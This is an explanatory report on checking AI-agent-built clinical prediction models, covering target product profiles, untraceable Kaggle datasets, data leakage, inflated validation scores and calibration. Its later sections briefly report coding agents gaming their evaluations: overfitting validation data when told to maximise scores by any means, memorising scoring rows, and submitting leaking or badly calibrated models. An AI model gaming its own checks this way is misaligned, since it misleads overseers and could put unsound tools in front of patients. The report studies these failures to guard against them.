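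The follow-up of the 109 articles gives a second estimate of how many models get used. Arshi and colleagues asked the developers, and 34 replied. Seventeen said their model was or had been in clinical use, typically at about five sites. Developers may exaggerate, and those with successful models were probably more willing to reply. But even if every model whose developer didn't reply went unused, the 17 are still about one in six of the 109. Four of the 17 had an external validation after publication, and none had an impact study. So the objection is right that most models go unused, but models did not need these tests to be used.

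Practical obstacles also used to keep weak models out of clinics, partly by accident. A ward cannot use a model from an article that omits the full formula, and turning a formula into software took a programmer. Even so, 161 of the 381 new covid-19 models came in a ready-to-use form such as a web calculator or a scoring chart. An agent that builds a model can now build the calculator the same afternoon, so the past rate of use is a poor guide to future use. Some models built on data that nobody can trace have already reached clinical practice.

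Wasteful duplication also does harm. Wynants and colleagues complained that there were hundreds of similar models and very few studies comparing them on the same patients. A hospital that wants the best model therefore has little evidence for choosing between them.

### Which checks get cheaper

The example assumes that checking stays the same while building gets cheaper, but agents can check work too. The best evidence for this comes from rerunning published analyses. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) gave an agent 20 published papers based on a large American cancer registry, along with the registry's data. They split the papers' findings into 2,190 separate claims, such as a single average age. The agent wrote its own code and reproduced 77.4% of the claims, with numbers counted as reproduced if they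 were within 5% of the published value.

Of the 420 claims that the agent did not reproduce, 251 failed because data was missing or had changed since publication, and 47 because the papers did not describe their methods fully. The researchers attributed another 48 to the agent. The agent also tried defensible alternatives to the papers' methods and flagged 55 of 579 findings as possibly fragile. Experts reviewed ten of the flags and found no real problem in nine, while one needed more work. This is reassuring about the papers, but it also means that people with medical knowledge still have to read the flags.

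Agents need the original code and data to do this well. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) describes a rerun of a social science study in which four decisions about whom to include were missing from both the study's article and its supplement. The original researchers' archived code showed all four. Without it, the agents guessed, and the number of people in their analyses varied by up to about 1,000.

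Checking code for known faults can also take less work, and software can do it automatically for some faults. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 published papers with data leakage across 30 scientific fields. It proposes building rules against leakage into the modelling software, so that a step that would leak information fails with an error whether a person or an agent wrote it. This works only for the kinds of leakage the rules cover.

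Agents that read only the finished paper are much weaker. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites tests from 2025 in which no language model found more than 21.1% of the serious errors in scientific manuscripts, and at least 94% of the errors the models reported were not among the known ones. The best models found 46.7% of the mismatches between papers and their code. In another cited study, an automated auditor did far better when it had the code and logs as well as the paper. Newer language models have probably improved on these scores, but a check that misses four in five serious errors would pass about 80% of unsound clinical models if each contained one such error. In the worked example, sound models would then make up just under 6% of those that passed, compared with 5% of the original 10,000.

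Even a perfect rerun only tests whether the analysis gives the reported answer. If data leakage inflated a model's AUROC, every rerun will produce the same inflated figure. Testing whether the model works on other patients requires their records. If another hospital shares its records, an agent can do the computing in hours, but the records may lack the predictors the model needs. The covid-19 validation had to leave out 94 models for that reason.

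Testing a model on new patients still means waiting for them. A hospital with 1,000 stays a month and the same sepsis rate as the Tufts hospitals would need about three months to see 100 sepsis cases. A model that predicts death within a year needs at least a year of follow-up, however many patients the hospital has. Agents therefore speed up catching faults in the code much more than finding out whether a model helps anyone.

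### The cost of going slowly

Waiting also harms patients, and Pujol and colleagues argue for speed. They accept that unchecked tools build up a "validation debt", but they think slow approval encourages people to work around it. They propose replacing Silicon Valley's old "move fast and break things" with a three-part approach, "go fast and fix things".

1. Before anyone prompts an agent, the team writes a target product profile. This document fixes the intended use, the patients, the accuracy required and the acceptable ways to fail.
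2. The hospital runs the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment with real-world data but without full integration into the health record.
3. After launch, automated "watchdog" agents keep auditing the model's output.

They would fast-track administrative tools, such as software that summarises meetings, and reserve rigorous testing for tools that affect diagnosis or treatment.

The article is an opinion piece and has no data on how the plan performs, but the worked example shows where each part could help. A profile takes little work and should improve the mix of models before any check, since it stops projects that no clinic needs. A sandbox is a stricter check than a manuscript review because it tests models on new data. Pujol and colleagues hope that it will let teams fix models in days. That might be possible for a broken data feed or an unexpected image format, but learning whether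 patients had the outcome takes longer. The watchdogs are the least certain part. In the Moorfields eye study, separate runs of one agent made the same mistake, so a watchdog built on the same language model as its target could miss the target's mistakes.

Cutting back on validation would not remove all the delay either. Hospital staff interviewed for *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a study from a European research network, said buying and installing an AI tool commonly took many months and sometimes more than a year. They described an opaque process with many steps that depended on one another. One radiologist said the price and the lost working time sometimes made a new application not worth trying.

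Whether speed saves lives depends on how harmful the unsound models are. Suppose a sound sepsis model prevents 19 deaths per 1,000 sepsis patients, the gap between the observed and projected death rates in the San Diego study, and hospitals use every model that passes the check for equal numbers of patients. The first row of the worked example has two unsound models for each sound one, so using them all saves lives overall if an unsound model causes fewer than 9.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. In the second row the limit drops to 4.5, and with the stricter check it rises to 45.

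An unsound model that staff ignore may cause almost no deaths, but one that reassures doctors about patients in the early hours of sepsis could easily exceed the lower limits. There are so few impact studies that a hospital can't tell which kind it has. Testing on new patients for three months delays the benefit of a sound model by that long, while an unsound model that skips the test can keep doing harm until someone notices.

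## Fixing the clinical purpose and tracing the data

Testing a model on new patients takes months, but within days, and before an agent writes any code, a team can write down exactly what the model is for and find out where the data came from. A team that skips these checks may later run a careful test of a model built for the wrong job, or test a model on records of patients who never existed.

### A profile for a sepsis model

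Pujol and colleagues want teams to write a specification called a target product profile before the first prompt. The profile has to be precise enough that a model can fail it. The version for medical AI, which they credit to Parsa and colleagues, covers the intended use, the required accuracy, the limits that the staff's workflow imposes, and safeguards for when the model goes wrong.

A short profile for a sepsis model might look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and a real hospital would set them with its doctors and nurses.

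| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Patients | Adults admitted to the hospital, from arrival until a doctor first orders antibiotics |
| Decision | Whether a nurse asks a doctor to examine the patient within 30 minutes |
| Outcome | Sepsis in the next 12 hours: a culture, a course of antibiotics and a rise of at least two points on the organ-failure score |
| Available information | Only results already in the record at the moment of prediction |
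| Required performance | Catches at least 60% of sepsis cases, with at most four false alerts for each true one. Of patients given a 10% risk, 8% to 12% develop sepsis |
| Tolerable errors | Unnecessary examinations within the alert limit. Missed cases, if the share caught in each age group and sex stays within 10 percentage points of the overall share |
| Intolerable errors | A low score when a data feed has failed, or a message telling staff that a patient is safe |
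| Workflow | One alert to the patient's own nurse, with repeats muted for two hours. All tests run with the mute switched on |

The profile sets no minimum AUROC, because an AUROC covers every possible threshold and the nurses will work with only one. A limit on false alerts is easier to judge. In a hospital with 1,000 stays a month, 33 of them involving sepsis, as at the Tufts hospitals, a model that just meets the profile would raise about 20 true alerts and 80 false ones, or about three alerts a day. Nurses can say in advance whether they would respond to all of them. On the Tufts figures, version 2 of the Epic model would fail at a threshold of 25, with about six false alerts for each true one.

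The row on available information specifies when the prediction is made, which many researchers leave vague. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit Sepsis*, a review of 75 studies, lists this timing among the poorly reported details and rates 45 of the studies at high risk of bias. The table also sets a limit on false alerts, which the melanoma request in Aachen lacked.

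### Why the profile comes before the first result

A team that sees results before fixing its target can adjust the target to fit them. *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models* lists ways researchers do this by hand. They can pick the dataset with the best score, change the outcome, or try one cut-point after another until the AUROC looks good.

An agent can do the same much faster. Suppose a team asks for "a good sepsis model" and lets the agent choose among three definitions of sepsis, four patient groups and five alert thresholds, which makes 60 combinations. If each had a 5% chance of looking good by luck, and the results were independent, the chance that at least one looked good would be 95%. Real combinations overlap, so the true figure would be lower. Still, the agent would report the best-looking combination, and the team could then say it had wanted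 that definition, patient group and threshold all along. A profile leaves only one combination to test.

A team should be able to revise its profile, recording the date and reason, because clinicians often discover what they need by trying a prototype, and a target written before then may be impossible to meet or too easy. But if the team revises the profile after seeing test results, it needs new test patients, because it may have chosen the new target to fit the old results.

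The profile also determines which data are suitable, and a team that starts from a convenient file is limited to the questions that file can answer. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of AI for chronic kidney disease. Sixty used the same public file of 400 cases or a direct copy of it, and ten used other public benchmarks. All 70 built models that recognise existing disease rather than predict future disease. The studies that did predict future disease used sources such as registries and long-term patient cohorts, which record the predictors before the outcome occurs.

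### Nine questions to ask of a dataset

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (2026), Gibson, White and colleagues used nine of its items to judge where datasets came from. Code & Cure's podcast episode about the study, *If You Cannot Trace The Data, Do Not Trust The Model*, lists the source, dates, setting, preparation, outcome and missing values among the points they checked. The nine questions below cover these points, each with the kind of answer a sepsis team should expect.

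| Question | An adequate answer (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Who collected the data, and why? | The hospital, in the course of ordinary care |
| When did collection start and end? | January 2022 to December 2024 |
| Where, and at how many sites? | Two hospitals in one city |
| Which patients does it include and leave out? | All adult admissions except transfers from other hospitals |
| How did the collectors clean and check it? | A program merged duplicate records and logged how many it removed |
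| What is the outcome, and who decided which patients had it? | A program applied the rule in the profile, and doctors checked 200 records |
| What does each column mean, and when did staff take the measurement? | A unit for every value, and the time each result reached the record |
| How many patients are there, and how many had the outcome? | 60,000 stays, 1,980 of them with sepsis |
| What is missing, and how did the collectors handle it? | 70% of stays have no lactate result, and the field is blank |

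The question about timing also helps a team find data leakage, because the team must know when a result arrived to tell whether it came too late.

Researchers can meet these demands. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* found that nearly all of its 36 studies reported the source, dates, setting, eligibility rules and outcome. By contrast, *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that reporting was poor overall and significantly worse for machine learning than for conventional statistics, although it scored the two groups against different versions of the checklist.

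### Two files and 125 studies

Kaggle, which Google owns, is a website where people share datasets and compete to build models. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology, was looking there for datasets to use in his research when he began to wonder where they came from. He and his colleagues checked two popular tables of patient data, one on stroke and one on diabetes, against the nine items, and neither table met any of them. Nothing showed when, where, why or how anyone had collected the data.

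According to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, the tables also contained thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, whereas real records have many gaps. The Code & Cure hosts, one of them an emergency doctor, describe more problems in the diabetes table. Blood glucose is measured at one moment, and HbA1c reflects average glucose over about three months. The two should rise and fall together, but in this table they were only weakly linked. Each measure also had only 18 different values among about 100,000 people.

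These signs don't prove that anyone invented the records. Someone may have deleted incomplete rows or rounded the measurements without saying so, but that would also make the data unsafe to use. Gibson and colleagues conclude that nobody can verify that either file is authentic, and that researchers should not use them to inform research or practice. One of the files was labelled for educational use only.

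Researchers had nevertheless used the two files in 125 published studies of clinical prediction models. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* reports that the studies came from 32 countries, and that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made recommendations for practice. Gibson's team found evidence that three of the models had been used clinically, and a medical device patent that cited one. Developers had built another 11 into computer or phone tools, and two of those, both stroke calculators, were still online when the study came out.

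The evidence of clinical use seems to rest largely on developers' own statements. Retraction Watch describes one team that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third that said it was deploying its model in a local heart clinic. These claims may be exaggerated, but three cases could also be an undercount, since Arshi and colleagues found a much higher rate of use when they asked developers directly.

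The models also spread through review articles. Gibson's team found 86 that cited the studies. Adrian Barnett, the statistician who supervises Gibson, calls this a "laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original data. Some of the studies credited the stroke data to respectable sources, but the sources conflicted. Two studies named clinics in Bangladesh, while others credited clinical volunteers or health records from the consulting firm McKinsey.

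Some researchers have defended their use of questioned data by pointing out how many others had used it. After Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, a researcher defended one of the studies by listing 25 other articles that had used the same data. *Scientific Reports* retracted that study in April 2026 because the researchers could not establish where the data came from or whether it was accurate. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that in July another group justified using the stroke table because more than 100 articles had used it. The group took that figure from Barnett's own work on why the data was unreliable.

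The university's announcement of the study (QUT, 2026) reported seven retractions by 10 July, fewer than 6% of the 125 articles. The study cannot show how common such files are, because the researchers chose these two for their missing documentation. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out.

### The stroke photographs

Gibson found a worse case with a quick search for "Kaggle" and "stroke". A December 2025 paper in *Scientific Reports* described a model for detecting strokes from photographs of faces, to enable rapid treatment. One of its two training sets was a Kaggle collection that supposedly showed 1,024 different patients. It included Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig, some of them several times. Many of the other pictures showed people with Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial nerve that can look like a stroke but has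 a different cause. A model trained on these images might learn to recognise drooping faces, but it could not reliably tell a stroke from Bell's palsy, which is what a worried patient needs to know.

Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but this did not get it removed. He then matched four of the images to an old paper in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association* and alerted the journal, which complained about copyright. Kaggle had removed the collection by July 2026. Its page now returns an error, with no explanation of what was wrong with the images. On 29 June, *Scientific Reports* retracted its paper that used the images, but at least two other papers published in 2026 also used them.

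Kaggle says the two tables do not break its terms. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the platform relies on its users to report where data came from, and that synthetic data is legitimate for benchmarking and development but not as primary evidence for medical decisions. This distinction is fair. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* uses such a file only to benchmark methods, and its researchers state that they cannot confirm whether the 1,000 records came from real patients. But the distinction protects patients only if users can see which files are synthetic, and neither table had that information. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician who helped develop the reporting guidelines, accepts that repositories cannot control how people use their data but thinks they should improve the documentation.

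### Why a held-out test misses the fault

All of these models could have passed internal validation. Suppose someone writes a short program that generates fake stroke records, with strokes more likely as age and glucose rise, plus some random variation. A model trained on 80% of the records will learn the program's rule. It will do well on the other 20% because they follow the same rule, and its calibration will look good too. The AUROC measures how well the model has recovered that rule, and it would be the same whether or not the rule held for any real person.

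Duplicates raise the score further. If a row in the test set has one exact copy elsewhere in the file, there is about an 80% chance that the copy was in the training data, so the model may have memorized the answer. An agent can delete duplicates, but the remaining invented rows would still be consistent with one another.

A second file helps only if its data have an independent origin. Uddin (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to generate the 50,000 artificial records in *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset*, basing them on the Kaggle stroke table. He clearly labelled them as synthetic, but a team that overlooked the label could train a model on the Kaggle table, test it on these records, and call a good result external validation. Uddin also left some values missing on purpose, for users to practise on. Missing values therefore don't prove that a table describes real patients, although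 a suspicious lack of them is a good reason to question where the data came from.

### Why an agent is likely to choose such a file

An agent asked to find a public dataset and build a stroke model will probably look for a file that it can download at once, with tidy columns, a clear outcome and many earlier papers for comparison. The Kaggle stroke table meets all of these conditions, and its lack of missing values makes the code easier to write.

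Better-documented data is often harder to get. MIMIC-IV, a large collection of hospital records that researchers often use for sepsis models, is free, but users need credentials and must accept a data-use agreement, as *i2b2-ML* describes. A person has to complete these steps, so an agent working alone would tend to pass over the better source. This is a prediction from how agents work, not a measured result, but Gibson gives the same explanation for human researchers, who save a great deal of time by using existing data.

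The published papers make the problem worse. An agent that must state where its data came from, as Wu and colleagues' manuscript system must, could find the Bangladeshi clinics or the McKinsey records named as a source in an earlier article and repeat the claim with a proper reference.

The simplest remedy is for a person to choose the dataset or give the agent a list of approved ones. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) reports that Felix Ritchie, who developed a widely used framework for safe access to data, wants a public register of validated, ethical datasets. Until one exists, a team can have the agent answer the nine questions from the data owner's documents and stop if any answer is missing. An earlier paper that used the file does not count as a source. The agent can also count duplicates and distinct values, check that related measurements move together,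 and run a reverse image search on a sample of photographs. These checks take minutes in total, and they can give a strong reason to reject a file but only weak evidence that it is genuine.

### What good documentation does not settle

A dataset can have good answers to all nine questions and still describe the wrong patients. MIMIC-IV covers 364,627 people, all from one medical centre in Boston. The Pima diabetes dataset also has a known origin, but its 768 records are of Pima women in Arizona from the late 1980s. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* cites a finding that 71% of diabetes prediction studies from 2018 to 2023 trained models on the Pima dataset. It also cites a finding that the AUROC of models built on such narrow groups falls by 0.06 to 0.11 when researchers test them on real-world populations. Even with good documentation,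 the team has to compare the people in the data with the patients in the profile.

The labels may also be wrong. Cabitza (2026) considers the assumption that correct and objective labels exist perhaps the most fundamental flaw in medical machine learning. The rule in the sepsis profile, for example, requires a culture and a course of antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is recorded as not having it. A model trained on those labels partly learns to predict when doctors will suspect sepsis, and it is trained to treat the cases they miss, where a warning would help most, as free of sepsis. Doctors can estimate how often this happens by reviewing a sample of the records, including some that the rule marked as free of sepsis.

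Consent is a separate question. Another Kaggle collection contained children's faces that its creator had gathered from websites about autism. Dominy reports that more than 90 papers had used it by December 2025. For Better Science (2026), a blog about research misconduct, reprints a journal's warning about one of those papers. According to the warning, some of the people pictured reportedly had no autism diagnosis, and there was no information about consent. The researchers told the journal that they had not known about these problems.

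Even real consent may not cover a new use. Several of the dental journal's photographs appeared to show a girl who, Barnett said, had consented to the original paper but not to a public download. An ethics committee can often approve a study of hospital records without asking each patient, but its approval may not cover sharing the data or selling a model built from it. Before the agent gets the file, someone should check that the approval covers the use in the profile.

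## Checking the model before it leaves the developer

With a clear profile and a traceable dataset, an agent can produce a trained model within a day. Before the model goes to another hospital, a journal or a regulator, its developer can use the same stored records to check for four problems: leakage, scores inflated by chance over many attempts, poor calibration and weak performance in subgroups. The leakage check comes first because leakage distorts the results of the other three.

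The best evidence on how agents handle these checks comes from *Auto-MD-bench*, an October 2026 benchmark of 15 prediction tasks from 10 datasets, including death in intensive care, readmission of patients with diabetes, survival after breast cancer and hourly sepsis warnings. Four agents attempted every task three times, with 12 hours per attempt, and never saw the outcomes of the test patients. Two of them are Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, and Autoresearch, which is Codex instructed to change one thing at a time and keep only what raises the score. The other two, AIDE and AI Scientist v2, are research systems that search through a branching tree of versions. All four ran on the same language model, Qwen3.8 Flash, and the benchmark compared them with simple baseline models that had fixed settings.

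### Leakage

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (Ramadan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same stay. It had an AUROC of 0.976 on MIMIC-IV, a large Boston dataset, but it is useless for warning a doctor on the first day because coders finalise those codes after the patient has left. The strongest predictors included the codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Although the dataset's documentation warns against using the codes this way, 37 of 92 frequently cited studies that used MIMIC data to predict an event within the same stay did so.

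Leakage takes several other forms, and most have a recognisable sign.

| Kind of leakage | Clinical example | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Later information | A model that predicts death 48 hours into intensive care uses the total length of the stay | A few predictors give an implausibly high score |
| The outcome's own definition | An autism screening model uses answers to the questionnaire that decided who counted as autistic | The score collapses without those answers |
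| The same patient on both sides | A patient's first admission is in the training data and the second is in the test data | The score drops when the developer splits the data by patient |
| Unequal time windows | Records of septic patients stop at onset, while other patients' records run to discharge | Time since admission is a strong predictor |
| Telltale identifiers | The hospital numbered patients with the disease first | The score drops when the developer shuffles the numbers |
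| The outcome inside a calculated predictor | A readmission model uses an average calculated from the readmission labels | Risks match outcomes in validation but not in the test set |

These mistakes are not limited to beginners. The length-of-stay example comes from *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026). The researchers found the fault in their earlier version during an audit and replaced all their results. *Label leakage unmasked* describes the autism models, and *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes the unequal windows and the numbered patients. An agent in *Auto-MD-bench* made the last mistake in the table.

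The second kind is common in research on kidney disease, which doctors diagnose partly from a blood test for creatinine. A model given the creatinine result mostly relearns the diagnostic rule. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) reports that accuracy rose steadily as the leakage got worse. Leaking models therefore look best in comparisons of published results.

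Agents write leaking programs too. *SemPipes* (2026) reports leakage in several programs that agents had written, including some by AIDE. For a model that makes predictions throughout a stay, masking the later data can expose the problem without anyone reading the code:

1. Run the program on the complete records of the test patients and save its alarms.
2. Delete the last part of each record and run the program again.
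3. Compare the alarms at the hours that remain.

Developers can check whether a program uses future data by deleting the end of a patient's record and running the program again. Suppose a patient has 40 hourly records and the developer deletes everything after hour 24. The alarms for hours 1 to 24 should stay the same. If the alarm at hour 10 changes, the program used data from after hour 24 to set it. *Auto-MD-bench* kept between 40% and 90% of each record and flagged a program if more than 0.1% of its alarms changed. Of 13 runs by AIDE and AI Scientist v2, three failed, all by AIDE. Rerunning those three on the complete records produced the same alarms as before, so random variation did not cause the failures.

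Masking misses some problems. If the total length of stay appears in a patient's first row, it survives the deletion and the test passes. The test also can't detect patients who appear in both the training and the test data. To catch these problems, the developer has to split the data by patient and check when each value became available. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time at which the record system stored a value, because other dates can mislead. For example, hospitals mark some diagnoses as "present on admission", but coders add that mark after they assign the codes. An agent can take just seconds to compare the stored times with the prediction time, but someone who knows the hospital's records has to explain what each time means.

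Signs of a doctor's own suspicion, like the antibiotic orders in the first Epic model, need a different test from leakage in timing, and *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) treats the two separately. The developer can measure the effect of these signs by scoring only the predictions made before staff began to act. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) did this for the first Epic model, using 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 with every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, with only those made before the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of sepsis stays, an order came before the patient met the criteria, so most of the model's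 apparent skill came from doctors' own suspicions.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, repeated the test on version 2. Under the definition of sepsis it was trained on, the AUROC was 0.89, and it did not change when they left out predictions made after the first order for cultures or antibiotics. This may be partly because that definition dates sepsis from the culture or the antibiotics. Leaving out predictions made after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC to 0.75. The hospitals and definitions differ between the two studies, but version 2 seems able to predict sepsis before doctors act.

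### The best of many attempts

The next fault can occur even when the code has no mistakes. Suppose an agent builds 30 versions of a sepsis model, each with a true AUROC of 0.80, and scores them on a validation set of about 200 patients with sepsis and 1,800 without. Because chance affects which patients are in the set, each score has a standard error, or typical error, of about 0.02. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 30 scores would be about 0.84 on average, two standard errors too high. With 1,000 versions, it would be about 0.865.

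The errors in the scores are correlated because every version is tested on the same patients. If the set happens to contain unusually clear cases of sepsis, all the scores rise together, which doesn't help one version beat another. Only the luck that differs between versions inflates the winner's score. If the errors have a correlation of *r*, the inflation is √(1 − *r*) times what it would be with independent errors, or about 0.32 times when *r* is 0.9.

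| Versions compared | Average inflation, independent errors | Average inflation, correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 30 | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| 1,000 | 0.065 | 0.021 |

Real versions also differ in quality, so the winner is often better than the rest and its win depends less on luck. The table is therefore closer to a worst case than a forecast.

An untouched test set removes the inflation. Its patients played no part in choosing the winner, so luck is as likely to lower the winner's score as to raise it, though the score still has a standard error. This works only if the test set is used once, because a developer who scores two finalists on it and reports the higher score reintroduces the inflation shown in the second row of the table.

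How much agents overfit, meaning that their gains fail to carry over to new data, seems to depend on the size of the validation set and the prompt. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had Claude agents search for good models on eight datasets, none of them from hospitals, with at least 5,000 validation examples in each. Under a neutral instruction that ended "Let the metric decide", the agents overfit little. When the researchers gave the agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

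*cua-speedrun* (2026) describes an agent that had a validation set of only six AI models for developing a way to predict a model's score on a long benchmark from its results on a few tasks. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on those six models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. A hospital with 200 sepsis cases has a validation set somewhere between those of these two studies in size.

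In the medical tasks of *Auto-MD-bench*, the validation score that agents reported for their chosen model exceeded its test score by an average of 0.006 for Codex, 0.008 for Autoresearch, 0.012 for AI Scientist v2 and 0.047 for AIDE. The number of attempts doesn't explain the differences, because AIDE saved about 25 versions per run and AI Scientist v2 saved 41. Faulty validation is a likelier cause. In one run from a later experiment, AIDE built predictors from patients' identity numbers, which the test file did not contain, and the model's AUROC on the test set was 0.442. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) offers a related hypothesis, not yet tested, that the gap grows more with the number of different validation methods among the versions than with the number of versions. Choosing the version with the highest score would then favor the one whose validation method inflates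 its score most.

The remedy is to stop the agent from scoring its own work. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) split the labelled data once, before the search began. The agent trained on 80% of it. A separate program scored every version on another 10%, whose labels the agent couldn't see, and used the last 10% only to pick the final winner. With this split, results kept improving between 24 and 72 hours of search, and the researchers concluded that the overfitting in earlier work came mostly from noisy scoring. Bertran and colleagues also tested telling the agent only whether each version beat the best so far. Their agents did at least as well with this feedback as with the full score.

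The wording of the prompt also helps. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), one of two agents memorised the rows used to score it, but stopped after the researchers added a paragraph to the prompt saying that a held-out set existed.

A developer should also check how well a model built from randomly chosen inputs would perform. KOSMOS, an AI scientist system, proposed a set of 12 genes for predicting which prostate cancers would return after treatment. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) compared it with 5,000 random sets of 12 genes. The proposed set ranked patients better than about 98% of the random sets, but 37% of the random sets separated high-risk from low-risk patients at least as strongly. They classed the result as plausible but uncertain, a weaker conclusion than a score reported alone would suggest.

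### Calibration and how to repair it

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far predicted risks are from observed rates. The developer sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, usually ten, and in each group compares the average prediction with the share of patients who had the outcome. ECE is the average of these gaps, with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b|$$

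Here *n_b* is the number of patients in group *b*, *N* is the total number of patients, *p̄_b* is the average prediction in the group and *ȳ_b* is the share of the group who had the outcome. For example, if one group has 800 patients with an average prediction of 4% and 5% of them develop sepsis, and another has 200 patients with an average prediction of 30% and 20% of them develop it, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.028.

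A model that gives every patient the average risk has an expected calibration error (ECE) near zero but cannot identify the sick ones, so the developer has to read ECE alongside the AUROC. Because ECE is an average, it can also hide a large error among the few high-risk patients who trigger alerts, so a plot of all the risk groups is safer. How much error is acceptable depends on how common the outcome is. Dutta and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.05 for version 2 of the Epic model in a population where 2.9% of visits involved sepsis, so the average error was larger than the average risk.

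Giving extra weight to a rare outcome during training is a common cause of bad calibration. Suppose 5% of patients have the outcome. To keep the model from predicting that everyone is healthy, developers often count each of these patients 19 times, which gives the 5% the same total weight as the other 95%. This also multiplies the predicted odds by 19. A patient with a true risk of 5% has odds of 1 to 19, so the model predicts odds of 19 to 19, or a 50% risk.

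| True risk | Prediction after weighting | Prediction after dividing the odds by 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 1% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% | 83% | 20% |

The patients rank in the same order in every column, so the AUROC does not change. But a doctor who examines everyone with a predicted risk above 20% would examine everyone with a true risk above 1.3%.

Dividing the odds by 19 corrects the predictions exactly only if the model fitted the weighted data well. Otherwise, the developer can recalibrate the model on held-out patients by checking how often the outcome occurred at each predicted risk and adjusting the predictions to match. This step must not use the test patients either. Developers can also train without weights and lower the alert threshold to 5%, which is the same as alerting at 50% with them.

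The agents in *Auto-MD-bench* often skipped the repair. The main score in this table is the average over all 15 tasks, rescaled so that 0 is an uninformed guess and 1 is perfect, so an AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.60.

| System | Main score (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline models | 0.487 | 0.027 |
| Codex | 0.517 | 0.086 |
| Autoresearch | 0.518 | 0.075 |
| AIDE | 0.474 | 0.128 |
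| AI Scientist v2 | 0.355 | 0.072 |

AI Scientist v2 has the lowest score mainly because 12 of its 45 submissions had the wrong format and counted as zero. Codex and Autoresearch each beat the baselines on 14 of the 15 tasks, but had about three times the baselines' calibration error.

Two habits accounted for over 90% of the extra error. In 14% of valid runs, the agent blended several models by averaging each patient's rank, then submitted the rank as if it were a risk. That gives the patient in the middle of the list a 50% risk, although only about 11% of hospital stays in the readmission task led to a readmission. In another 9% of runs, the agent weighted or resampled the rare events without recalibrating. After such weighting, the average ECE was 0.008 when agents recalibrated and 0.160 when they did not.

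The researchers then tested whether the agents would do better if told that calibration mattered. On the readmission task, they changed one line in the description, from maximising AUROC to maximising AUROC and minimising ECE. The average ECE fell from 0.172 to 0.016, and the AUROC stayed about the same (0.676 before, 0.683 after). Ten of the 11 valid runs included a calibration step, up from one before the change. This was a single task, and most of the gain came from agents that had been doing badly. Autoresearch already had an ECE of 0.005 on this task before the change.

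The new goal didn't protect against leakage. In one run, AI Scientist v2 mistakenly put the outcome into a predictor and then calibrated the model on the leaking predictions. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) on the test patients was 0.071, more than four times the average for that group.

A coding agent's calibration also depends on its language model. Running Codex with two other models barely changed the main scores (0.517 to 0.520), but the average ECE fell to 0.041 with gpt-6-luna and 0.029 with Gemini 3.8 Flash, close to the baselines' 0.027. The main score does not show which language models produce poor calibration, so the developer has to measure ECE every time.

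A model can also get a good main score despite errors in its code. Eight of the 79 valid submissions on survival tasks mishandled patients whose follow-up ended before anyone knew their outcome, for example by counting them as deaths. All eight still beat the baseline.

### Subgroups and unfamiliar patients

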